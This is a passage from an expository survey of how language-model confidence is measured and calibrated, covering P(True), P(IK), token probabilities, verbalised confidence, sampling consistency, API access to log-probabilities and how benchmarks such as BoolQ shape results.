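Calibration was worse when the models had to write out the chosen option in full, the default in BIG-bench, than when they chose a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" did more damage, reducing both accuracy and calibration. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and including five or 20 examples in the prompt did not correct the bias. Kadavath and colleagues made this change to test whether a model could judge each option on its own. With an ordinary list, a model only has to compare the options, and their result suggests that this easier task partly explains the good calibration on such lists.

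These findings apply to base models given a favourable prompt. The researchers took the solved examples in the prompt from the test sets, so the examples closely matched the questions. They also briefly tested models trained with human feedback, whose probabilities looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature largely corrected this.

### P(True) on the models' own answers

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had each model judge its own answers with P(True). Later studies usually renormalise this score over the labels for "True" and "False":

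$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$$

"Baikal" and "Lake Baikal" can both receive a high P(True), but the score depends on how the model responds when asked whether an answer is true. On the answer options that people wrote for BIG-bench, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

The researchers then sampled answers from the models on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in the missing last word of a passage), the programming test HumanEval and the maths word problems of GSM8K. Without solved examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 0.5, though for the largest model it still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration and had a smaller effect on the AUROC. The examples therefore seem to have helped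 the models use the scale more than recognise mistakes.

Showing the model more of its own samples also helped. The prompt lists five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas", followed by a question about whether a particular one is correct. For the third president of the United States, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. Performance improved considerably on the three tasks with short answers, but less on programming and maths problems, where an answer is a whole program or worked solution. A list of short answers shows which one recurs, so this form of P(True) can reflect agreement between samples as well as the model's judgement of a single answer.

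P(True) was useful for choosing which answers to keep. Answers that scored above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and the gap widened with model size. The models' ability to judge answers thus improved faster with size than their ability to produce them.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested simpler scores that need no second question. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens had some power to separate right from wrong. So did the entropy of the model's answers to a question, which they estimated from 200 samples:

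$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[-\log P(A \mid Q)\bigr]$$

This method assumes that a model will keep giving the same answer if it can answer correctly, and will give many different answers if it can't. It worked less well on HumanEval as the models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs.

### P(IK), a trained forecast for the question

Kadavath and colleagues obtained P(IK), a forecast of whether a model can answer a question, by adding an extra output to the model and training the whole network along with it. They had also tried having the model write a percentage in words, but saw no large gains in early experiments.

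The table gives results for the largest model after training on TriviaQA alone and on four tasks. Neither set of training tasks included GSM8K. The AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest.

| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
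| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often not on new kinds of task, even where it ranked questions well. The difference was clearest on arithmetic, where a model trained only on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.928, higher than on trivia itself, but had a Brier score of 0.194. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave nearly every question a low P(IK). Broader training did not fix calibration on unfamiliar tasks, since on GSM8K it replaced underconfidence with overconfidence.

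P(IK) changed with information in the prompt, although no one had trained it to. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the score rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt. On maths problems, correct hints raised the score and irrelevant hints lowered it, while incorrect hints partly misled the model.

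A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data and compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it answered correctly than on those that only the other did (0.463 against 0.408 for the first model, and 0.477 against 0.409 for the second). The score therefore contains some information about the particular model, but these gaps of about 0.06 are small compared with how much the score varies with question difficulty.

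### When self-verification is worth a second pass

P(True) requires the model to process a second prompt, so its practical value depends on how much it adds to the probabilities from the first. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five small open models with TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. The prompt listed the options, and Phalod then computed the probability of each option's full text instead of its label. One baseline renormalised the sequence probabilities over the options, and the other renormalised the geometric means:

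$$c_{\text{sum}} = \max_i \frac{P(a_i \mid q)}{\sum_m P(a_m \mid q)} \qquad\qquad c_{\text{avg}} = \max_i \frac{P(a_i \mid q)^{1/L_i}}{\sum_m P(a_m \mid q)^{1/L_m}}$$

Here $q$ is the question prompt and $L_i$ is the number of tokens in option $a_i$. Averaging brings the options' confidences much closer together. If two options of six tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1, the more likely one has a confidence of 0.62 with geometric means and 0.95 with sequence probabilities.

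The table shows the AUROC of each score with the default prompt for P(True).

| Model | Test | Geometric mean | Sequence probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Phi-2 | TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
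| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

On the science questions, P(True) clearly improved ranking for the Qwen and Phi models. On TruthfulQA, it did worse than sequence probability for every model, and TinyLlama's P(True) was worse than chance, tending to score wrong answers higher than right ones. Phalod suggests that a model's check of its own answer can catch a reasoning error but will repeat a misconception. Phalod presents this only as an interpretation, because the two tests differ in many other ways. The wording of the verification prompt made little difference on ARC-Challenge, but on TruthfulQA, telling Qwen2.5-1.5B that it was auditing an answer raised its AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

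Better ranking did not generally come with better calibration. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) had an ECE of 0.239, compared with 0.166 for the geometric mean and 0.155 for the sequence probability. Phi-2 was an exception on the same test, with an ECE of 0.064 for P(True) and more than 0.13 for both baselines.

The comparison between P(True) and the sequence probability isn't quite even, because the two scores sometimes applied to different options. P(True) was computed for the option with the highest geometric mean, while the sequence probability was computed for the option it ranked highest. For Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, the sequence probability had the lower AUROC but also the lower area under the risk-coverage curve (0.233 against 0.275), which implies that more of its selected options were correct. The study also has no score based on option labels, the format in which Kadavath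 and colleagues found the best calibration, so P(True) may have been compared with weaker alternatives than a well-designed multiple-choice test would include.

In Phalod's results, the margin computed from the geometric means ranked answers better than the top option's probability in nine of the ten combinations of model and test, though usually by less than 0.05. The entropy, computed from the same means, was usually the weakest of the three scores.

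### The final answer or the whole solution

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a confidence score can count the tokens in the full response or only those in the final answer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to score confidence on three sets of maths word problems with five open models. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, an abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes the same comparison. Single-pass scores take the arithmetic or geometric mean of the token probabilities from the original response, over either the final answer or the full response, while multi-pass scores require running the model again.

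Final-answer token probabilities were almost useless as a measure of confidence. Qwen3-8B answered 95.8% of GSM8K problems correctly, and its final-answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.042, equal to its error rate. On GSMHard, a harder variant, its accuracy was 81.0% and its ECE was 0.190, again equal to its error rate. These matches mean that its confidence was close to 1 on nearly every answer, right or wrong. This fits the explanation that the model copies earlier mistakes, because its reasoning has already determined the final answer by the time the model writes it.

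Averaging token probabilities over the full response gave a lower ECE than averaging over the final answer in all 15 combinations of model and test. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, ECE was 0.053 with the full response and 0.166 with the final answer. Ma and colleagues attribute this to small differences that add up over a solution. In a plot for that model, the running averages for responses with right and wrong answers start out similar and then diverge. The geometric mean had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean for all five models on GSMHard, probably because it is more sensitive to the occasional unlikely step.

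However, a low ECE here is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks. If a score is overconfident in every bin, its mean equals the accuracy plus the ECE. On that assumption, the arithmetic mean of Llama-3.2-3B's token probabilities averaged about 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.89 on SVAMP and 0.89 on GSMHard, while the model's accuracy was 78%, 82% and 26%, respectively. The score hardly changed on the much harder GSMHard problems, and its ECE there was 0.636. It looked fairly well calibrated on the easier problems largely because the model's accuracy happened to be close to the usual token probability.

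Among the multi-pass scores, P(True) improved calibration most for the two Llama models. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, its ECE was 0.333, against 0.622 for the mean probability of the final-answer tokens. For the other three models, it was nearly as overconfident as the final-answer probability. Ma and colleagues also added the true-or-false question directly after the original response, so that the model did not have to process the problem and solution again. This cut the number of extra tokens by 88% on average, with a similar ECE.

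Their other multi-pass score uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. They kept the response fixed, ran the model over it $T$ times with different parts switched off, and measured how much the predictions for each final-answer token disagreed:

$$\text{BALD}_j = H\bigl(\bar P_j\bigr) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\bigl(P_{t,j}\bigr)$$

$P_{t,j}$ is the distribution over possible tokens at position $j$ in run $t$, $\bar P_j$ is the average of these distributions, and $H$ is the entropy. If every run gives the same distribution, the two terms are equal and the disagreement is zero. A fixed formula converts low disagreement into high confidence. On GSMHard, this score had the lowest ECE for every model, between 0.028 and 0.188. But it took about five runs to become stable, and the researchers chose the dropout rate separately for each model and test. The other scores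 had no setting to tune, so tuning may explain part of the advantage.

### Which commercial services return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its token probabilities. Users of a commercial model can read only those that the provider's API returns, and in late 2026 it often returns none.

In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the settings for token probabilities from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI lists "none" as a setting for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore cannot return token probabilities. Researchers can study token confidence in some GPT-6 models, but only when the models answer without reasoning.

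An API that accepts requests for token probabilities may return only some of them. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of each chosen token, but that requests for two or more alternatives at each position failed for several of these models. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. The probabilities of the chosen tokens are enough to compute a sequence probability or a geometric mean, but the margin and the renormalised option probability also require the probabilities of the alternatives.

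Google has moved towards giving less access to token probabilities. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform Vertex AI in July 2025. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, why newer models did not return them, and the reply was that this is intended for all 3.x models. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but another user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the 2.5 models had stopped returning them too. Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, a Japanese-language list of optional request settings, has no entry for token probabilities. The forum reply does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released for general use on 13 October 2026.

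The evidence on whether Anthropic's Claude provides token-level scores dates from 2024, when Zhang and colleagues wrote that commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude usually did not.

Where a service returns only text, researchers can estimate the probability of a short answer by asking the same question $K$ times and counting how often the answer appears:

$$\hat P(a_i) = \frac{n_i}{K}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times answer $a_i$ came up. The estimate is coarse, with a standard error of about 0.14 for ten samples if the true probability is 0.7. Using the most frequent answer's frequency as the confidence also tends to overstate that answer's probability, because which answer comes up most often depends partly on chance. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on the open model Baichuan2-13B-Chat, the sampled frequencies had a higher ECE than the token probabilities on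 all four multiple-choice tests, including 0.121 against 0.064 on ARC-Challenge.

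## Confidence stated in words or numbers

Researchers can get verbalised confidence from any model that follows instructions by asking how sure it is, even when the service doesn't provide token probabilities. Like P(True), this method avoids the problem of probability being split among different wordings of the same answer. However, the stated number depends on how the prompt asks for it, and it is usually one of a few round values.

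### Ways of asking

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared most of the requests in this table.

| Way of asking | Gist of the request | Confidence used |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and number together | Give your answer and your confidence in it, from 0 to 100, and nothing else | The number |
| Reasoning first | Work through the question step by step, then give your answer and your confidence | The number |
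| Second turn | (After the answer) Give the probability that your answer is correct | The number |
| Several guesses (top-k) | Give your k best guesses and the probability that each is correct | The probability of the best guess |
| Fresh conversation (self-probing) | Here are a question and a possible answer. How likely is the answer to be correct? | The number |
| Confidence in each step | Break the problem into steps and give your confidence in each | The product over the steps |
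| Scale of phrases | Choose the phrase that describes how likely your answer is to be correct | A number assigned to the phrase |

A researcher can ask for the answer and the confidence together, which takes only one short reply, such as "3, 85%". If the researcher instead asks for the confidence in a second turn, the answer is already fixed, so rewording the confidence request doesn't change it.

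Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues proposed the top-k request, which makes the model consider alternatives, in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). If only one guess can be right, the probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, so a model that gives its second guess 30% can't give its first 95% without contradicting itself.

Self-probing is based on the observation that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own. The new conversation doesn't indicate that the model wrote the answer, so any tendency to favour its own answers is less likely to affect its rating. The request resembles P(True), except that the model writes its confidence as a number instead of the researcher reading it from token probabilities.

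Multiplying the confidences of separate steps quickly gives a low number. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. This product is the right probability only if errors in different steps are independent and any one error makes the answer wrong.

To measure the calibration of confidence stated in words, researchers must convert the phrases to numbers. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, offered models 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", and took the numbers from a study of how people perceive such words. "Unlikely" became 0.2, "About Even" 0.5, "Likely" and "Probably" both 0.7, "Highly Likely" 0.9 and "Almost Certain" 0.95. No phrase stands for a number between 0.25 and 0.5 or above 0.95. A model that is right 99% of the time when it chooses "Almost Certain" will therefore look slightly underconfident just because of the conversion.

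### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to show that a language model could learn to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a base model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer, whether right or wrong, and a target confidence.

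That confidence was GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions of the same kind, such as adding numbers with a certain number of digits. The model therefore learned how often it succeeds at a kind of question, not whether a particular answer was right. Even an easy sum got a low confidence if it belonged to a difficult group.

GPT-3 wrote a percentage in one version and chose one of five labels in another. The researchers converted the labels to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the midpoints of five equal intervals. They used arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" as labels because these worked slightly better than "lowest" to "highest". The model had evidently learned what the names meant from the training examples.

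Lin and colleagues then tested the model on two new sets of arithmetic questions. One contained multiplication and division, and the other had questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. The table gives the Brier score and a calibration error computed like ECE, with equal numbers of answers in each bin. The trained true-or-false score is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to "True" after an answer, once trained on which of its answers were right. The constant is the single confidence value that scored best on the training questions.

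| Score | Many right answers: Brier | Many right answers: calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier | Multiplication and division: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised, percentages | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Verbalised, five labels | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Token confidence, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Trained true-or-false score | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
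| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On the questions with many right answers, stated percentages clearly tracked correctness best. GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 65%, compared with 21% in training. The model raised its confidence on this unfamiliar material, but not enough to match its higher accuracy. Token confidence was at a disadvantage because GPT-3 spread its probability over many correct answers.

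Lin and colleagues say the stated confidences generalise reasonably well to both sets. On multiplication and division, however, the percentages did no better than the constant, and GPT-3's untrained token confidence had lower errors than either form of stated confidence.

The range of confidences in the training examples also limited how well the training carried over to other questions. The trained model seemed to write only percentages it had seen in training. When the researchers trained it on multiplication and division instead, where GPT-3 was rarely right more than half the time, its Brier score on the questions with many right answers worsened from 0.220 to 0.363.

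The model had learned more than to state low confidence when a question contained large numbers. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicted difficulty from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its Brier scores on the two sets were 0.297 and 0.177, worse than those of both verbalised versions, although the five labels were barely better on the questions with many right answers. GPT-3 was also nearly as well calibrated as the trained model when it was given 50 examples in the prompt instead of training. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it to judge difficulty from scratch, which suggests that it already had some of the relevant information.

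### Asking chat models without training them

Xiong and colleagues tested whether models would state useful confidences if one simply asked. They used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B on eight sets of questions, covering:

- common sense (StrategyQA and Sports Understanding)
- maths word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP)
- working out dates and counting objects
- professional law and business ethics, both from MMLU

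When the models stated a numerical confidence with each answer, it was mostly between 80% and 100%, and usually a multiple of five. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. Accuracy was far lower than stated confidence, with an average ECE of 0.52 for GPT-3, 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4. The average AUROC rose only from 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4, so even the best model's confidence did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones.

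Reasoning before answering lowered the calibration error, mainly because more of the answers were correct. On GSM8K, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80% and lowered its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10. But its AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55, which means its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 got 93.6% of its answers right and gave a confidence of 100% on every one, so its ECE of 0.064 was just its error rate, and its confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

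No prompt was best in every case. Self-probing had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4, and top-k did best on GPT-3.5. Averaged over five sets of questions, top-k gave GPT-3.5 an AUROC of about 0.65, compared with 0.56 for reasoning first. But the top-k prompt allows no explanation, and GPT-3.5 got only 23% of the GSM8K problems right with it. The effect of top-k on calibration is less certain, because the paper gives its average ECE as 0.178 in one table and 0.246 in another. Asking for confidence in each step reduced the ECE on three of the five sets relative to reasoning first but increased it on the other two.

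Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token-based scores on GPT-3. The token-based scores were better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522, but neither separated them well.

### Agreement between several answers

Consistency confidence is the share of repeated samples that agree with the chosen answer, the same count that can stand in for a token probability when a service returns only text. If each of the $M$ samples also comes with a stated confidence $c_i$, Xiong and colleagues weight the count by it:

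$$c_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = \tilde y]\; c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i}$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the chosen answer, $\hat y_i$ is the answer in sample $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers "1912" three times, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 95%, and "1913" twice, at 60% each. The consistency confidence of "1912" is 3/5, or 0.60. The weighted version is higher, at 280/400, or 0.70, because the model stated higher confidence when it answered "1912".

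Xiong and colleagues call this formula averaged confidence, although it does not average the stated numbers. The stated confidences affect the result only when the samples disagree. If all five samples agree, the result is 1, even if the model stated 50% every time. Later studies also use the plain mean of the stated numbers, which is 0.80 in the example above.

With GPT-3.5, confidence measured by agreement among five sampled answers was much better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones than a single confidence number stated by the model. All the prompts asked the model to reason before answering, and the results are averages over five sets of questions.

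| Score | Samples | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 1 | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Consistency | 5 | 0.187 | 0.730 |
| Consistency weighted by stated confidence | 5 | 0.148 | 0.745 |

The gain was largest on GSM8K, where consistency alone raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927. Wrong calculations tend to produce different answers, while correct ones all end in the same number. On professional law, the AUROC rose only from 0.522 to 0.656. Additional samples helped less and less, and each one requires the model to generate another full response.

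The researchers also tried to make the model's answers disagree, since a confident model should keep its answer. They paraphrased the question or added a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a random answer. Hints gave a slightly lower ECE than simply repeating the question (0.173 versus 0.187) but also a lower AUROC (0.696 versus 0.730).

Another method uses only the order of the guesses in repeated top-k lists, not the stated numbers. It estimates the answer probabilities that best explain which guesses usually came before others. For GPT-4, the average ECE was 0.069, compared with 0.120 for consistency, and the AUROC was almost the same. The order of the models' guesses was apparently more reliable than their stated confidence.

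### Why a few round numbers are a problem

Newer models' stated confidence still clusters on round numbers. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. Each of the six models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values.

Recalibration can correct such numbers on average, for example by replacing every 95% with 85%, but it can't distinguish between answers with the same stated confidence. A system that declines to answer below a threshold must therefore keep or drop each group of tied answers together.

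When a model states only a few distinct confidences, users have few thresholds to choose from for rejecting predictions. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B classify 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 benchmark as positive or negative. The model stated only eight different confidences, between 60% and 98%, and more than half were exactly 95%. Rejecting predictions below one confidence threshold removed 23.6% of them and left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next threshold removed 39.7% and left 98.7%. A user who needs 98% accuracy would therefore have to reject another 16% of the predictions, even though the first threshold falls only 0.1 percentage points short.

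The clustering also appeared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, and on three other tests: five-way sentiment, the topic of a question, and how well a product matches a search. Asking for a number from 0 to 9 did not help, since Qwen3-32B then used seven values on SST-2, mostly 8 and 9.

### How drawing the curve changes the ranking

Scores with few distinct values also distort the comparison of methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, so higher is better. A score with eight values produces only a few points on this curve, and the program has to interpolate the rest. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next threshold.

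The choice between a straight line and a step matters because the curve, by convention, ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything. Scorer A gave a confidence of 0.6 to all ten answers, six of which were right, so its curve has only two points, 0.6 at the start and 1 at the end. The area under the curve is 0.8 with a straight line and 0.6 with a step. A can only reject answers at random, so the extra 0.2 from the straight line doesn't reflect any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

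The table shows averages for Qwen3-32B over the four tests. The cost counts all tokens, relative to asking for the class alone.

| Method | Area, linear | Area, stepwise | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
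| Mean stated confidence, four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Token confidence | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |

Consistency falls from first place to last. Token confidence has hardly any ties, so its score stays the same and it rises from last to third. Consistency had placed first because of the straight lines: with four samples, it can take only four values for the most frequent class, and its low AUROC confirms that it ranked these predictions poorly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistency also fell from first to last of four methods.

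Stepwise interpolation slightly understates the achievable accuracy in the middle of the curve. A system could reject a random part of a group of answers with tied confidence, which would raise accuracy gradually between two thresholds. At the end of the curve, where only the most confident group is left, random rejection does not raise accuracy, so the step is exact.

The result also limits what one can conclude from consistency's success on GSM8K. With only two to ten classes to choose from, there are few possible wrong answers, so a model can easily make the same mistake four times.

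### Weighting the digits

A model that writes "95" has also given probabilities to the digits it did not write. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to compute an expected value:

$$c = \frac{1}{100}\left(\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2 = d)\right)$$

Here $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ is the units digit. Suppose the model writes 95%, with probabilities of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 as the tens digit, and 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 as the units digit. The expected value is 87 from the tens plus 4 from the units, so the stated 95% becomes 0.91. The formula is an approximation because the units digit's probabilities are conditional on the tens digit that the model wrote. It also needs an adjustment for 100%, which has three digits.

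On SST-2, weighting raised the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the predictions instead of 39.7%. Over the four tests, the stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as with the mean of four stated confidences, but with a quarter of the computation. Weighting mostly breaks ties, since the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. It leaves the overconfidence in place, as the ECE barely changed (0.235 to 0.234).

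Lin and colleagues had used the same idea in 2022. If GPT-3 gave equal probability to the labels for 70% and 50%, they counted its confidence as 60%. This reduced the Brier score of the five-label version from 0.290 to 0.260 on the questions with many right answers. However, the method requires token probabilities, and many of the services for which verbalised confidence is attractive do not return them.

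### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang tested whether models use confidence numbers better on a different scale. They compared how often right and wrong answers received a confidence near the top of the scale, and expressed the result as an efficiency, where 1 means that the confidence reflects all the information available. A scale from 0 to 20 did better than one from 0 to 100 for all six models, and for an older one they added as a check. Efficiency rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick.

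Part of the gain may come from the measure, which counts a confidence as high if it exceeds 90% or 95% of the scale. The effective cut-off therefore depends on how coarse the scale is. On a scale from 0 to 10, for instance, only 10 counts as high. Merdjanovska and colleagues did not use a fixed cut-off and found almost the same stepwise area for scales of 0 to 9 and 0 to 100 (0.716 and 0.713 for Qwen3-32B).

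Unusual scales caused problems. When Dai and Wang raised the lower end of the scale to 60, the models did not spread their confidences over the new range, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the confidences were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's numbers were clearly outside the permitted range.

### Changing the wording

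Xia and colleagues asked nine models in seven different ways for their confidence in the same answers. The requests differed in the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), in the key word ("probability", "confidence" or "certainty"), and in whether the model wrote a number, chose a phrase or chose a lettered phrase. The questions came from four factual question sets, including TriviaQA. For each answer, the researchers converted the seven confidences to a scale from 0 to 1 and computed their standard deviation.

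| Model | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.051 |
| GPT-4o | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.070 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.080 |
| Mistral-123B | 0.085 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.130 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.249 |
| Random numbers | 0.272 |

Larger models' confidence was generally more stable, at least within the Qwen and OLMo families. The smallest OLMo model's confidence varied almost as much as random numbers would. Changing the scale or the key word had less effect than switching to phrases, and the smaller models had the most trouble with lettered phrases. Even a stable model's confidence in a single answer could vary a great deal. For one answer about a children's television series, GPT-4o's confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95.

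Telling a model to be confident or cautious had little effect on its calibration in an earlier test. Xiong and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.27 when GPT-3.5's prompt began with "You are a confident GPT" and 0.28 when it began with "You are a cautious GPT".

Xia and colleagues conclude that wording affects verbalised confidence more than token confidence or P(True). However, they reworded the request for confidence when testing verbalised confidence, but reworded the request for the answer when testing the other two scores. When they reworded the request for the answer for all three scores, verbalised confidence was the most stable, with an average standard deviation of 0.032, compared with 0.061 for P(True) and 0.084 for token confidence.

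Stated confidence can be stable without being informative, as when a model always writes 95%. Qwen2.5-72B had the smallest variation but an ECE of 0.40. Its stated confidence also hardly changed when the researchers replaced an answer with one that meant something else. Mistral likewise stated 0.85 or 0.95 for every genre it had proposed for the television sitcom *Amen*.

All these tests were in English. The "language variations" in the title of Xia and colleagues' paper are differences in wording, so their results do not show whether a model states the same confidence in another language.

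## How BoolQ, HellaSwag, TriviaQA and other benchmarks shape the result

A benchmark determines which answers are possible, how often a guess is right and what counts as correct. All three affect measured calibration and discrimination, even when the model and the way of asking stay the same.

| Benchmark | Answer format | Accuracy of random guessing | What the confidence is about |
|---|---|---|---|
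| BoolQ | Yes or no | 50% | That the chosen answer is right, or that the answer is "yes" |
| HellaSwag | One of four endings | 25% | That the chosen ending is the original one |
| MMLU | One of four lettered options | 25% | That the chosen option is the one in the answer key |
| TriviaQA | A few words of free text | Close to 0% | That the answer passes the correctness rule |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative | 50% | That the class matches the label people gave |
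| Banking77 | One of 77 types of customer request | 1.3% | That the class matches the label people gave |

Lucky guesses limit how well any confidence score can separate correct answers from wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. Its confidence is 1 when it knows the answer and equals the chance of a lucky guess when it doesn't, so it is perfectly calibrated in every format. Its AUROC is 1 on open questions, where almost every guess fails, but 0.93 with four options and 0.88 with two, because lucky and unlucky guesses have the same confidence. An AUROC on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, is therefore not directly comparable with one on TriviaQA, which has open questions.

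### Yes-or-no questions: BoolQ

*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains about 16,000 yes-or-no questions, mostly from Google searches. For each question, an annotator found a Wikipedia passage containing the answer and marked the answer as yes or no. One question is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" According to the passage, the team reached the finals once and lost, so the answer is no.

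In BoolQ's training set, 62.3% of the answers are yes. A model that always answered yes with a confidence of 0.62 would have an ECE of about 0 on questions with the same share of yes answers, without reading any of them.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Three of the researchers relabelled 110 questions and agreed with the original labels on 90% of them. Six of the disagreements were debatable, and in the other five the annotator had misunderstood the passage. A model that read every passage perfectly and was 99% confident in its answers would therefore look somewhat overconfident.

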